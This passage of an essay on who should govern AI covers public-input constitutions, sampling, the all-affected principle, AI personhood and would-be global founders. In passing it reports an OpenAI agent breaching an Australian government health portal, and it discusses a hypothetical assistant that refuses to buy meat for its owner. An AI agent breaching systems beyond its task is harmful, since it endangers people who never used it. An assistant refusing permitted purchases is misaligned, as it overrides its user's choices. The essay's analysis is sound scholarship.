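The researchers hired the survey company PureSpectrum to recruit 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. The company's demographic tools did not allow them to match it by race. They also left out anyone who had neither read about generative AI nor discussed it with family or friends, because a trial run without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed that the filter would cause little bias, since 58 per cent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But the other 42 per cent amounted to more than 100 million adults. Some of them may have learned about the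 technology by the time of the experiment, but people who know nothing about chatbots may still have to live with their effects.

According to Anthropic's *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023), the invitation read "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied 21 statements to start, seven of which came from Anthropic's existing constitution. Each participant normally had to vote on 30 statements before writing one. Participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

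Moderators reduced the list to 275 statements by removing duplicates, nonsense, insults and anything they judged irrelevant. For example, they removed a proposal that the AI should report illegal activity, because changing the constitution could not give the model the means to do so. This was sensible on technical grounds, but it meant that participants could not ask Anthropic to build a model that reported crimes. In Miller's terms, the researchers had set the scope as well as the constituency.

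They then ranked the statements by "group-aware consensus". Polis sorted the participants into two groups based on their voting patterns, estimated the probability that a random member of each group would agree with a statement, and multiplied the two probabilities. An invented example with groups of 900 and 100 people shows the effect.

| Statement | Agreement in the large group | Agreement in the small group | Agreement overall | Score |
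|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 95% | 50% | 90.5% | 0.475 |
| Y | 86% | 86% | 86% | 0.740 |

More people support X, but Y has the higher score because the small group counts as much as the large one. The experiment's cut-off was 0.723, so Y would enter the constitution and X would not. The rule protects minorities, which many democrats would welcome, but the researchers adopted it without a vote among the participants. They also set the cut-off so that the public's constitution would contain 95 ideas, as Anthropic's did. Matching the number made training more likely to work and the two models easier to compare.

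About half the ideas in the public's constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public's version put more emphasis on objectivity and on access for disabled people. The researchers trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and the public's model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test.

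The researchers also compared each model's answers to political questions with those of American political groups, from very conservative to very liberal. Surprisingly, the model trained on the public's principles matched every group less well than the other model did, by two or three percentage points. Huang and colleagues think this was because it refused more often to give an opinion. Americans had asked for an impartial chatbot, which would not answer political questions as they do, so a developer who wanted to represent the public would have to choose between following its instructions and imitating its opinions. The study did not directly measure how well either model followed its constitution.

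### A sample needs a population

Huang and colleagues say that researchers must define the relevant public, since otherwise they may assume that one group's views hold for everyone. They chose the United States partly because several of them lived there and knew it well, and they do not claim to have found the will of even the American public. Their frankness is admirable, but familiarity with a country is a practical rather than a democratic reason for asking only its residents.

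A sample represents a particular population, which someone has to choose before recruiting anyone. Suppose that 80 per cent of Americans support a principle and 40 per cent of people elsewhere do. A representative sample of Americans would approve it by a wide margin. A representative sample of 1,000 people from the whole world would include only about 42 Americans and would reject the principle, with about 42 per cent in favour.

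Asking more people would not settle which result should count. A random sample of 1,000 usually comes within about three percentage points of the true figure for its population, and one of 100,000 within about a third of a point. But a larger sample of Americans only shows more accurately what Americans think. An assembly chosen by lot has the same limitation, because the organizers need to decide whose names go into the draw. In *OpenGovHub discussion*, Davies listed such an assembly in September 2024 among five ways for citizens worldwide to deliberate about AI.

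Some organizers have since included people from more countries. In late 2023 Meta and a Stanford University laboratory brought together 1,545 people from Brazil, Germany, Spain and the United States to discuss chatbots. The Collective Intelligence Project later began its Global Dialogues, which ask people in dozens of countries about AI. In August 2025 OpenAI published a comparison of its written rules for its models with the judgements of more than 1,000 people from several countries, and it changed some of the rules as a result. These exercises answer the complaint that only Americans had a say. But someone still had to choose which countries would take part in Meta's forum, which included Germany but not Nigeria.

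Sampling the whole world would avoid that choice but require others. With 1,000 places, each participant would represent about 8.3 million people, and about half of United Nations members have fewer people than that. Organizers could reserve a place for every country, but this would favour people in small countries, as giving each state one vote does. They would also need to reach the more than two billion people who do not use the internet.

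### Who could overrule the public

In *Democratic AI is Possible* (2025), Ovadya, Redman and colleagues rate such exercises by how much power they transfer. At level 0, a company or government decides alone. At level 1, the public informs its decision. At level 2, the public drafts a decision that takes effect unless the company vetoes or amends it under rules set in advance. At level 3, decisions are binding. At level 4, binding processes start automatically under agreed conditions, and at level 5, democratic bodies also decide when and how to use these processes.

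They place both Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's forums at level 1. The table adds OpenAI's grants and Yudkowsky's proposal.

| Scheme | Who takes part | Who chooses them | What they decide | Who can overrule them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent extrapolated volition (never built) | Everyone alive, through predictions | The programmers | What the machine does | The programmers or a Last Judge, until the machine becomes irreversible |
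| OpenAI's grants | People whom ten teams recruited | The teams, which OpenAI picked | Proposals that test the methods | OpenAI |
| Collective Constitutional AI | 1,002 American adults | The researchers, through a survey company | Principles for a research model | The researchers, and Anthropic for its products |
| Meta's 2023 forum | 1,545 people in four countries | Meta and Stanford | Views on how chatbots should behave | Meta |

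Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic used one clause of the public's constitution to train a model it released. In January 2026 Anthropic published a new constitution that its own staff had drafted for its commercial model, Claude. The 2023 experiment showed that a company can train a model on the public's principles, but it did not commit Anthropic to doing so again.

The levels make it easy to see when a company claims to be more democratic than it is, but they help less with the boundary problem. Ovadya and colleagues assume that organizers define the "constituent population" before the process begins, and they judge representation by how well participants reflect it. An assembly of Americans could reach level 3 with excellent representation while making binding rules for a model that people use in India. Ovadya and colleagues say the case for sharing power is stronger when a decision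 substantially affects outsiders who cannot easily avoid the effects. That is close to the all-affected principle, but their framework does not require organizers to apply it when they choose the population.

### Whether these procedures are democratic

In 2025, the philosophers Nick Schuster and Daniel Kilov made the broader criticism that all current proposals for democratic alignment use undemocratic procedures, according to Steingrüber and Baum's *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025). Alignment means making AI systems follow the right aims or rules. The criticism covers collecting moral judgements from large numbers of people, training models on human ratings of their responses, and Constitutional AI.

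Steingrüber and Baum reply that the charge confuses the technical problem of making a system follow a rule with the problem of deciding what the rule should be. Developers could leave that decision either to moral experts or to the people affected, and all three methods are compatible with either choice because they address the technical problem. The Anthropic experiment supports this reply, since the researchers used the same training method for a constitution from the company and one from the public. But the reply shows only that developers could use these methods democratically. Whether they have done so depends on who took part and how much power they had, and the experiments so far fall well short on both.

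Steingrüber and Baum also ask why anyone should prefer the public to experts. If developers could prove that a moral rule was correct, the proof would justify imposing it. Nobody has such a proof, so supporters of democratic alignment hope that a fair procedure can justify imposing the rule instead. But the procedure also needs a justification, because even a free and equal vote relies on moral assumptions that some people reject. Steingrüber and Baum call this the bootstrapping problem, and it resembles Whelan's regress. They add that people who disagree deeply may agree only on rules too weak to regulate an AI system, as the clause with 85 per cent support illustrates.

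They think the most promising argument for democracy is that without it, developers might coerce people through an AI system's rules. On their view, an AI assistant's refusal to buy meat is not coercion if its owner can easily buy the meat herself or switch to another assistant, but it may be if she can no longer shop without that assistant. Abizadeh would object that having alternatives does not restore a person's independence, but his argument concerned threats of force, and the assistant makes no threat.

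If Steingrüber and Baum are right, governments could prevent much of this coercion by making sure that people can choose among AI systems with different rules, without holding a vote on any system's rules. Steingrüber and Baum recommend such safeguards against monopoly, along with a mix of expert judgement and public participation. Competition would protect people who choose their own AI assistant, but not job applicants when an employer uses AI to sort applications, because they cannot switch to another system.

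## 2023 to 2026: whether AI's global reach makes everyone a member

When an employer uses an AI system to turn down a job applicant, the system may come from a company in another country, where she has no vote. Many people are now in her position, and some writers infer that everyone in the world should have a say in how companies and governments develop and use AI.

1. Everyone whom a power affects, or everyone subjected to it, belongs to the demos that should control it.
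2. Transformative AI affects every human being, or subjects every human being to its power.
3. So every human being belongs to the demos that should control transformative AI.

The conclusion that everyone is a member follows only if the relation AI has to everyone is the same relation that entitles people to a vote. It is plausible that AI will affect a farmer in Malawi and that people under a coercive government should have a vote in it, but these claims together do not show that the farmer should vote on AI. Someone who argues from effects has to defend the all-affected principle against the objections about interests and stakes, while someone who argues from subjection has to show that AI governs people as well as changing their lives.

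Companies can sell the same software in almost any country, which led the philosopher Johannes Himmelreich (2023) to write in *Against “Democratizing AI”* that "the society that lives under AI is the global society". Himmelreich opposes the call to involve more people in more decisions about AI, and those who make that call have to explain how several billion people could take part. Living under AI could also mean using it, being put at risk by it, or having to obey rules that it enforces, and these may not give a person the same claim to a say.

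### What everyone would control

Eva Erman and Markus Furendal also start from AI's global reach but draw a more democratic conclusion. In *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), they write that because AI affects everyone, its development and deployment should arguably be under democratic control. Their research project at Stockholm University studies the conditions under which the global governance of AI is democratic.

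In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, a comment in *Nature Machine Intelligence*, Erman and Furendal explain what democratic governance of AI would require. On their view, governance is democratic to the extent that the people it affects have a direct or indirect say in it on equal terms, so the people whom AI affects should decide together what its governance is for. They object to the usual way of judging a proposal to regulate AI, by whether it would prevent bad outcomes, such as biased systems, or promote good ones, such as economic growth, because this takes the goals as given and ignores who chose them. For example, a treaty could slow AI development to give researchers time to study the risks, or speed it up in the hope of finding new medicines sooner. Experts can estimate the effects of each policy, but everyone would decide how much risk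 a medicine is worth.

Some of their other work asks for less than an equal say in the goals. *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2024) assumes that legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, and finds that much existing AI governance lacks important properties needed for legitimacy. *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy* (2026) calls for structures that let those affected by AI influence its regulation. A person can influence a regulation by answering a consultation without having an equal part in deciding it. Erman and Furendal say that who should have a say depends on why people value democracy and what reasons there are to extend it to AI. This is close to Arrhenius's reply to Whelan, and it means that AI's reach alone cannot determine the electorate.

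The argument also has a gap, because the all-affected principle gives people a say in decisions, and AI is a technology, not a decision. *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Tallberg, Erman and colleagues, 2023) reports that some researchers regard AI as no more novel than the steam engine or electricity. Electricity affects nearly everyone alive, but that doesn't make them all members of a single demos. Where people can vote, they vote for the governments that license power stations and regulate electricity prices.

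Many bodies now make decisions about AI. Tallberg and colleagues cite a Council of Europe inventory that counted 154 regulatory initiatives from national authorities between 2015 and 2021 and 166 from international organizations. They describe the result as a regime complex, a set of partly overlapping arrangements with no central institution. The argument that AI's global reach makes everyone a member does not establish which of these bodies people should belong to. In Miller's terms, it defines a constituency but not its scope.

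One can repair this by applying the argument to a body that does not yet exist. The decision would then be whether to set up a common authority over AI, and with what powers. This founding decision would cover the whole world from the start, so this is the version of the argument that most plausibly includes everyone. Whether it does depends on how people are related to AI.

### Users who can leave

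In September 2026 OpenAI claimed 1.2 billion weekly users, about 14 per cent of the world's 8.3 billion people. Some of the other 7.1 billion use OpenAI's systems less often or use a rival's, and many use none. If everyone belongs to the demos for AI, most people must belong for some reason other than being OpenAI's customers.

Using a company's AI would be a weak reason for membership in any case. A user accepts the company's terms and can close her account if she dislikes them. The terms are legally binding, and they may apply California law to a user in India, who had no part in making it. But a bank's customers sign contracts too, and few people think this entitles them to vote on how the bank operates. As with Steingrüber and Baum's AI assistant, a customer's main protection is that she can leave. If she can't, her claim begins to resemble the job applicant's.

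Giving the vote to users alone would also endanger everyone else. Suppose OpenAI let its users decide whether to release a system that would be useful to them but put people everywhere at some risk. A little over 600 million votes, from about 7 per cent of humanity, would be enough to approve it. The other 93 per cent would include everyone who faced the risk without benefiting from the product.

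### Risks that nobody chose

In 2026 an OpenAI agent, an AI system that carries out computer tasks with little supervision, breached a health portal run by the Australian government. People who depend on such a portal may never have used an OpenAI product. The company did not give them orders or threaten them, and American law imposed no duties on them. An Australian therefore has no claim under the all-subjected principle, on either reading of "subjected", to a say in how OpenAI tests and runs its agents, but she does have one under the all-affected principle if the breach affected her interests.

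A critic of that principle could compare OpenAI with a burglar, whose victim is entitled to have him stopped and to receive compensation, but not to vote on what he does next. The comparison fits the breach itself, which nobody should have a right to commit, better than it fits the decision to build and run agents, which is lawful and will carry some risk of a breach however careful the company is. Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable. Australians can decide that for agents sold in Australia, but the people who decide how to test an agent in California answer to California and the United States.

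Nobody could have known before the breach whom it would affect, so giving those people a say beforehand would require including everyone at risk, as with Goodin's fishing crews. If a system can reach any computer on the internet, that means nearly everyone who appears in somebody's records.

But almost every activity puts other people at some small risk. If any risk at all earns a vote, the people under a flight path belong to the airline's demos. The obvious remedy is to require a minimum level of individual risk, but this gives odd results when a risk is spread over the whole world. A dam might give each of 1,000 people downstream a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying, while an AI system gives each of 8.3 billion people a 1 in a million chance. A threshold between those two levels would include the people below the dam and exclude everyone exposed to the AI system, even though the expected number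 of deaths is 1 for the dam and 8,300 for the AI system.

| | Dam | AI system |
|---|---|---|
| People at risk | 1,000 | 8.3 billion |
| Risk to each | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected deaths | 1 | 8,300 |
| People who pass a threshold of 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 | None |

With a threshold of 1 in 100,000, everyone below the dam has a vote on it and nobody has a vote on the AI system, although the system is likely to kill thousands of times as many people. The system's risk to each person, 1 in a million, is small compared with the average person's roughly 1 in 7,000 chance of dying on the roads this year. A defender of the threshold may answer that votes belong to individuals, and that no individual has much at stake in the AI system. This position is consistent, but it leaves decisions about the largest dangers to whoever creates them. Applying the threshold also requires an estimate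 of the risk, and estimates for advanced AI differ enormously. A company that put the chance of disaster at 1 in 10 million would conclude that it owed nobody a vote, while a critic who put it at 1 in 10 would say that the company owed everyone a vote.

If an AI system might kill everyone, each person's life is at stake, and nobody's stake is plainly many times larger than anyone else's. Angell and Huseby's rule, which gives people votes in proportion to their stakes, would then produce a result close to one person, one vote. The two rules diverge once benefits are also counted, because some people stand to gain far more than others from the same risk.

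If a possible effect is enough for a claim to membership, as in Goodin's formula, every human being already has a claim, and AI only adds to it. The same formula put everyone in the electorate for American farm policy. An argument that AI in particular makes everyone a member has to rely on a likely and serious effect. Transformative AI is defined as AI that brings about a change at least as large as the industrial revolution, which reached people who never saw a factory, through the price of their crops and the gunboats of countries that had factories. A change that large would probably reach everyone as well. But it would happen only if somebody built such AI, so the claim of people who have felt little effect so far rests on a forecast.

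### Rules that AI enforces

Erman and Furendal devoted an April 2023 essay to the distinction between governance of AI, in which people make rules for AI systems, and governance by AI, in which the systems help to make or apply rules for people. They conclude that handing certain forms of decision-making to AI would reduce political legitimacy.

Some governments have already handed part of their work to algorithms. Tallberg and colleagues describe Robodebt, an Australian scheme meant to detect mistaken social security payments. The government eventually had to cancel 400,000 wrongly issued debts. In the Netherlands, an algorithm mistakenly required tens of thousands of families to repay child benefits, which pushed them into poverty, and the government resigned over the affair.

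This is subjection on any reading, since a state can take money from people who do not pay what it says they owe. But the power belonged to the Dutch and Australian states, so the all-subjected principle gives the families a say in the government of the Netherlands or Australia and gives no vote to people elsewhere, such as in Peru. Most of the families already had that say. Dutch voters went to the polls two months after the resignation, and the same prime minister led the next government. The principle matters more for the foreign residents among these families, because people without Dutch citizenship cannot vote in national elections, and the Dutch data protection authority found that the tax office had used nationality in assessing claims.

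Wielinga and Buijsman (2024), in *A Relational Justification of AI Democratization*, use a test that does not depend on states. They start from the political theorist Iris Marion Young's view that a just society lets people help determine their own actions and the conditions in which they act. They infer that a group should have democratic control over an AI system to the extent that the system shapes what the group's members do. Taxi drivers would qualify if their company's software decides which fares they get, even though nobody has threatened them with force. The test accounts well for the drivers' complaint, but it produces a separate group for each system. It would put everyone in one group only if a single system shaped everyone's actions.

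If every state came to enforce its laws with AI, every human being would live under rules that AI enforced, but that would not make them all subject to the same power. A Kenyan would live under Kenya's rules and a Peruvian under Peru's, and each would have a claim to a say only in their own country.

The conclusion would be more plausible if all those states rented the same system from one supplier. The supplier could then make the law stricter in Nairobi and Lima at the same time by changing the system. But a state that could easily replace the system would still be in charge. If no state could, whoever controlled the system would have power over everyone, and people could not escape it by moving abroad.

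States could also create a single power on purpose. They might ban anyone from training an AI model above a certain size, set up an agency to enforce the ban in every country, and use AI to monitor the world's data centres. A ban with no territorial limit applies to everybody, so on Abizadeh's reading everybody could claim a say in it. Miller would answer that the ban subjects a shepherd without a computer only formally, just as American drug law only formally subjects a Norwegian teacher. For the shepherd to qualify by Miller's test, the new power would have to shape his life, perhaps by deciding who gets land, work or medical care, and he would need to have nowhere else to go.

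| Relation to AI | Who is in it | Affected? | Subjected? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses a system she can leave | Users | Yes | Only by a contract she can end |
| Runs a risk she did not choose | Probably everyone, in differing degrees | Yes, if a risk counts | No |
| Lives in a state that enforces its rules with AI | Residents of that state | Yes | Yes, to that state |
| Lives under one AI-enforced order that nobody can leave | Nobody yet | Yes | Yes, along with everyone else |

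The last row faces Miller's objection that nobody is subject to an order before its founding. The natural way to adapt the all-subjected principle is to count everyone the proposed order would govern. But the founders draft that order, so they would also determine the electorate. They could avoid consulting a country by exempting it from the rules, even if the new order would ruin its economy. The all-affected principle would still count that country's people, so here it protects outsiders better than the all-subjected principle.

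### A modest voice for outsiders

In 2023, Merel Noorman and Tsjalling Swierstra wrote that everyone affected by AI should have a say over the values built into it. William Chan, who teaches AI ethics at Cambridge, responded to proposals like theirs in *The boundary problem of democratising AI in the workplace* (2026). He accepts that companies' decisions about AI affect a great many people, but denies that this makes those people equal members of the group that should make the decisions.

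Chan uses four tests drawn from the debate about citizenship: whether a decision affects a person's interests, whether she shares solidarity with the other members, whether she is subject to the body's authority, and whether including her would have good effects. Employees do well on these tests because they share a culture and must follow senior managers' orders or risk being sidelined or leaving. Outsiders clearly pass only the test of affected interests. Chan doubts that making them equals would have good effects, because people who share little may vote for their own interests and outsiders can learn about AI without sitting on a company's committees. He concludes that companies should hear outsiders "to a modest degree" and leave the main decisions to their own staff.

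He argues that people who want to democratize AI face a dilemma. If they only want outsiders to have some say, the demand is hardly new, because companies already invite customers to test products before launch. If they want outsiders to have as much say as employees, they need a much stronger argument than the fact that AI affects outsiders.

Outsiders could also have powers that fall between those options, such as a veto over one kind of decision or the right to elect a third of an oversight board. Evidence that Wielinga and Buijsman cite suggests that such powers matter to people. In a 2019 study by Lee and colleagues, an algorithm divided goods among the members of a group. People thought it fairer when they could try other divisions, discuss them and depart from the algorithm's recommendation, but not when they were given an explanation of how it worked. Even so, 80 per cent of the groups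 changed nothing. Some may have found that the algorithm had done well, and people can think a procedure fair when it is not. But the participants could have changed the result, which people who test a product before its launch usually cannot do.

Chan does not think employees alone would be enough of a check. He wants firms to be more democratic inside, partly because staff who raise ethical concerns are easy to ignore or dismiss. But he acknowledges that the staff of a democratic firm might unanimously support a dangerous product, and that their unanimity would make it look more legitimate. In that case, he says, the wider democratic society has to restrain the firm. He sees no special boundary problem here, since the demos is the citizenry of a democratic state, and who belongs to that citizenry is a much larger question than AI.

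The Australian portal is a problem for Chan's argument because the citizens who can restrain OpenAI most effectively are Americans, and most of the people who use the portal are not. Chan moves the boundary problem from the company to the state, but it is as difficult at the state's border as it was in the case of the nuclear power station.

Chan's tests also give a different result for a founding. A company has employees before anyone asks who should share in its decisions, so it makes sense to ask whether outsiders resemble them. A founding has no staff or members yet, and favouring the people who happen to be present would assume the boundary that the founders are supposed to justify. A worldwide order backed by force would also govern the people who had been outsiders to the company, so they would pass the test of authority as well as the test of affected interests. Solidarity would still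 count against including everyone, as it does for Song, and the effects of including several billion people are unknown. The result would therefore depend on how much weight each test has, which Chan does not specify.

The other difference is that his modest voice is tolerable because a parliament can still pass a law if a company listens to everyone and then ignores them. Under a worldwide order, there would be no higher parliament to appeal to. People who had only been consulted before the founding would have no further protection after it, except whatever the founders had chosen to give them.

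Chan's argument holds for many ordinary decisions. A company choosing a chatbot's typeface, or even its training method, doesn't owe everyone in the world a vote. But a decision about a product could turn into something like a founding without anyone announcing it, for instance if a company's system came to run the courts and tax offices of most countries. Outsiders' claims would then be much stronger, and the company might still treat those claims as customer feedback.

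### Whether AI systems could belong

By the argument from AI's reach, every human being belongs, but neither of the argument's principles refers to humans. In *The Democratic Inclusion of Artificial Intelligence?*, Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg (2022) asked whether AI systems could qualify for the demos. They set aside whether including AI would be practical and do not assume that only humans can be members. If an AI system does not qualify, some relevant difference between it and a human must explain why.

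Taken literally, the all-affected principle might include existing AI systems. Laws that regulate AI affect these systems, and the systems have goals, so one can say that a law helps or hinders them. But viruses and trees also have interests in that sense. Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg reply that the affected interests must belong to a political patient, a being whose interests deserve political concern for its own sake.

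Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg consider two accounts of who counts as a patient. The first includes only beings that can form and pursue plans for their own lives, which would exclude today's AI systems but also small children and some people with intellectual disabilities. They reject it because it would imply that the interests of those people deserve no political concern. They prefer to count every being capable of conscious experience. On this account, a conscious AI would be a patient, as many animals are.

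If the all-subjected principle includes everyone with legal duties, then to join the demos an AI system needs only legal personality, the status of being able to hold legal rights and duties. Legislators can give this status to almost anything. India and New Zealand have given it to rivers, Saudi Arabia made a robot called Sophia a citizen, and in 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider creating a legal status of "electronic person" for advanced robots. A parliament could then add members to the demos by passing a statute, which is a strong reason to doubt this version of the principle.

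A stricter version includes only those over whom the law claims legitimate authority. A member must then be able to comply with the law and recognize it as legitimate, which takes some capacity for moral judgement. In 2022 Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg doubted that the AI of the time could comply. They cited a study of self-driving cars which found even Dutch traffic law too vague and too often contradictory for a machine to follow reliably. Language models have since become quite good at interpreting vague rules, and they can produce arguments for and against obeying a law. Neither ability shows that a model believes the law is legitimate, and there is no agreed method for telling whether it does.

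Beckman and Hultin Rosenberg conclude that, whichever principle one starts from, a member of the demos must be both a patient and an agent. A machine that could suffer but not make political judgements would be owed protection, much as an animal is. A machine that reasoned well about politics but had no experiences would have no interests for a vote to protect. Infants, too, are patients but not yet agents, so even a founding for all of humanity would include some people whose interests counted but who could not take part.

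If AI systems ever met both conditions, founders would have to decide how to count them. A person has one body and one vote, but a company can start a million copies of the same model and shut them down the same day. If each copy had a vote, whoever owned the most computers could outvote everyone else. If all the copies shared one vote, the founders would need a rule for when two copies had become different enough to be two voters.

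## 2025 to 2026: whether anyone could found an order for humanity

Even if every human being belongs to the founding people and, for now, no AI system does, membership doesn't give anyone the right to act for the rest. If six people inherit a house in equal shares, none of them can sell it without the others' permission. But more than eight billion people cannot draft a constitution together, so somebody would have to act for them.

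### Three tests

One can judge a would-be founder by inclusion, authorisation and revision. Inclusion means everyone had a chance to take part on equal terms. Authorisation means they gave the founder the power to act for them. Revision means they can later change or undo the result.

A founder can pass one of these tests and fail another. A company that surveyed every adult on earth and then did as it liked would have included everyone without being authorized by them. In November 1852 French men voted by about 7.8 million to 250,000 to restore a hereditary empire. Even if we accept that count, they had no way to vote the emperor out, and his reign ended only after Prussian troops captured him in 1870.

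Agné's claim that everyone may take part in a founding mainly concerns inclusion and leaves open how many people must agree. Revision matters most when a founder does badly on the other two tests, because people who can revise the order can repair a poor start. But everyone the order governs must have that power, since a company could truthfully call its order revisable even if only its directors could revise it.

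| Candidate | Inclusion | Authorisation | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| An AI company | No | No | By its directors, or by a state that can compel them |
| One state | Its own citizens at most | From its own voters, if elections are free | By its own institutions |
| A coalition of states | People whose governments take part | Through governments, where voters chose them | By the members, often subject to vetoes |
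| An assembly drawn by lot | An equal chance of a seat | Only if people vote to accept it, before or after | Not by the assembly, once it has dissolved |
| A vote of all adults | All adults | From those who vote yes | By another vote, if someone will hold it and obey the result |

### Companies

An AI company could probably act fastest, since it would already control the systems the new order depended on. Erman and Furendal explain that companies have epistemic authority, because lawmakers and the public rely on them for knowledge about AI, and market authority, because their money and products influence economic and political decisions. But neither kind of authority gives them permission to make laws and policies on other people's behalf.

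Erman and Furendal call someone who has that permission a democratic agent. Voters can grant it directly, as European citizens do when they elect the European Parliament. A body that already has it can also pass it on, as governments do when they appoint the European Commission. Nobody has granted it to an AI company, so even a company that faithfully carried the public's concerns to an international organisation would lack it.

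States sometimes delegate such powers to private bodies. The Geneva Conventions, for example, give the International Committee of the Red Cross a mandate to monitor how states apply humanitarian law. But Erman and Furendal point out that states usually delegate to charities and similar groups, whose authority is moral because people widely approve of their aims. They think such groups, and perhaps expert bodies, might one day receive powers over AI, but that companies are very unlikely to. A company can still strengthen democracy by being open and accountable, as long as it is not merely trying to win customers' trust.

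This seems right, and it is a stronger argument against a founding than against a company that takes on a limited public task, because delegation only passes on authority that already exists. Governments could hire a company to test AI systems under their existing laws, but no body has authority over all of humanity to delegate.

### States and coalitions

A state at least has citizens. The United States has roughly 240 million eligible voters, about 4 per cent of the world's adults. Their votes can authorise a president to govern the United States but not Brazil, however many of them vote.

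Perhaps the most favourable precedent is Japan's constitution. American officers drafted it in about a week in February 1946, during the occupation. Japanese women voted for the first time that April, and the new parliament debated, amended and passed the draft. After the occupation ended in 1952, Japan could have changed the constitution without asking Washington, but chose to keep it. So one state can begin a founding that another people later accepts. But a state that founded an order for the whole world would remain inside it, so nobody could find out whether people would keep the order without the founder's power behind it.

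A coalition would include more people. The Charter of the United Nations opens with the words "We the peoples of the United Nations", but the governments of 50 states agreed it at a conference in San Francisco in 1945. About 750 million people, nearly a third of humanity, then lived in territories dependent on colonial powers, and most of them had no part in choosing the delegates. Amendments to the Charter need the support of two-thirds of the members, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, so any one of the five can block a change that everyone else wants.

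Nearly every country now belongs to the United Nations, but a coalition of governments has no more authority than its members do. The V-Dem Institute, a Swedish research body that rates political systems, estimated that 72 per cent of people lived in autocracies in 2024. That includes India, which holds contested elections. Counting India as a democracy lowers the figure to about 54 per cent, but most people would still have a representative they could not freely choose or remove.

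### An assembly and a world vote

An assembly drawn by lot from the whole world would avoid that problem, if organisers could reach people without their governments' help. It would sample from everyone, whereas earlier public consultations on AI had to choose a population to sample. An assembly of 1,000 would have one member for roughly every 8 million people. Everyone would have an equal chance of a seat, which is a real form of equality even though almost nobody would get one.

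A group can resemble the public without having its authority. If a hospital found 1,000 people who closely matched a patient in age, health and outlook, and 900 of them agreed to the operation he needs, the patient himself would still not have agreed to it.

Members of an assembly also become less like the public as they work. In 2004 the Canadian province of British Columbia chose 160 citizens by lot to study its voting system for most of a year. They recommended a new system by 146 votes to 7. In a referendum the following May, about 58 per cent of voters supported it, just short of the 60 per cent the government required. The members may have understood the question better than the voters did. That would be a good reason for voters to follow their advice, but it would not mean that the voters had consented to it.

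People could authorise a world assembly by agreeing in advance to accept its decision or by approving its draft afterwards. Either method would require a vote of all adults, which does best on inclusion and authorisation. But if 60 per cent of the world's nearly six billion adults voted and a simple majority were enough, about 1.8 billion people, or 30 per cent of adults and 22 per cent of humanity, could bind everyone else. Many of the others would have voted no, not voted or been too young to vote, and some would have voted under governments that punish people for how they vote.

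Someone would also have to organise a world vote before any vote had authorised them to do so. Their role would be modest if they only counted ballots, but they would also have to decide the question on the ballot and the majority required. Even a large majority can approve an order that it has no means of ending, as happened in the French vote of 1852.

### A statement and an accord

In 2025 and 2026, campaigners, companies and governments took several public steps on AI in the name of very large groups. None of these steps was a founding, because none created an authority over everyone in those groups. The people who took them also used "for" to mean both acting for someone's benefit, as a doctor does for an unconscious patient, and acting with someone's authority, as a lawyer does for a client. A founder needs authority, which good intentions do not supply.

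In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence, meaning AI that could greatly outperform all humans at nearly every mental task. It called for a ban on developing such AI until there was both broad scientific agreement that this would be safe and controllable and "strong public buy-in". According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the signatories included five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and public figures from the left and the right. The Future of Life Institute later counted 134,015 signatures, about one for every 62,000 people in the world.

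The signatories spoke for themselves, but the organisers appealed to a wider public. In the Future of Life Institute's *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, they complained that companies were developing dangerous technology without "broad public consent". The statement does not specify which public must consent. The organisers' own poll, as reported in thezvi's *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, found that 64 per cent agreed and 5 per cent favoured the status quo, but it covered only Americans. If Americans later changed their minds and Indians did not, supporters and opponents of the ban could both claim public support.

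The statement also requires strong public support for lifting the ban but not for imposing it, even though a worldwide ban would bind people whom nobody had asked. Supporters can reply that a ban leaves people roughly where they are, whereas superintelligence might change their lives permanently. This is a fair reply for people who are content with their present lives. By December 2026, neither the United States nor China had adopted the ban.

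President Trump and executives from Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's new term for AI. The companies promised internal controls on their models, a team to check those controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board.

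The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the accord's stated aim as "a positive future for the American people and the world". Trump was the only one of the seven signatories who held elected office, and only Americans had elected him. The accord presents the world as a beneficiary, but nobody outside the room had authorised the signatories to act on the world's behalf.

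The accord created no legal duties. The government has appointed no common auditor, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" of federal officials that will consult consumers, religious organisations and companies and report within 120 days, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed with officials on 3 December to hire auditors by 31 December and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. They will also aim to have their board committees meet by the January date.

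These controls may well make AI safer for people everywhere, but the companies can change or abandon them without a vote by people abroad. In their 2026 chapter on legitimacy, Erman and Furendal argue that global AI governance needs robust legal frameworks to be effective and legitimate. The accord acknowledges that legislation may make sense later, but the legislators who pass an American law would still answer only to American voters.

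### Two dialogues

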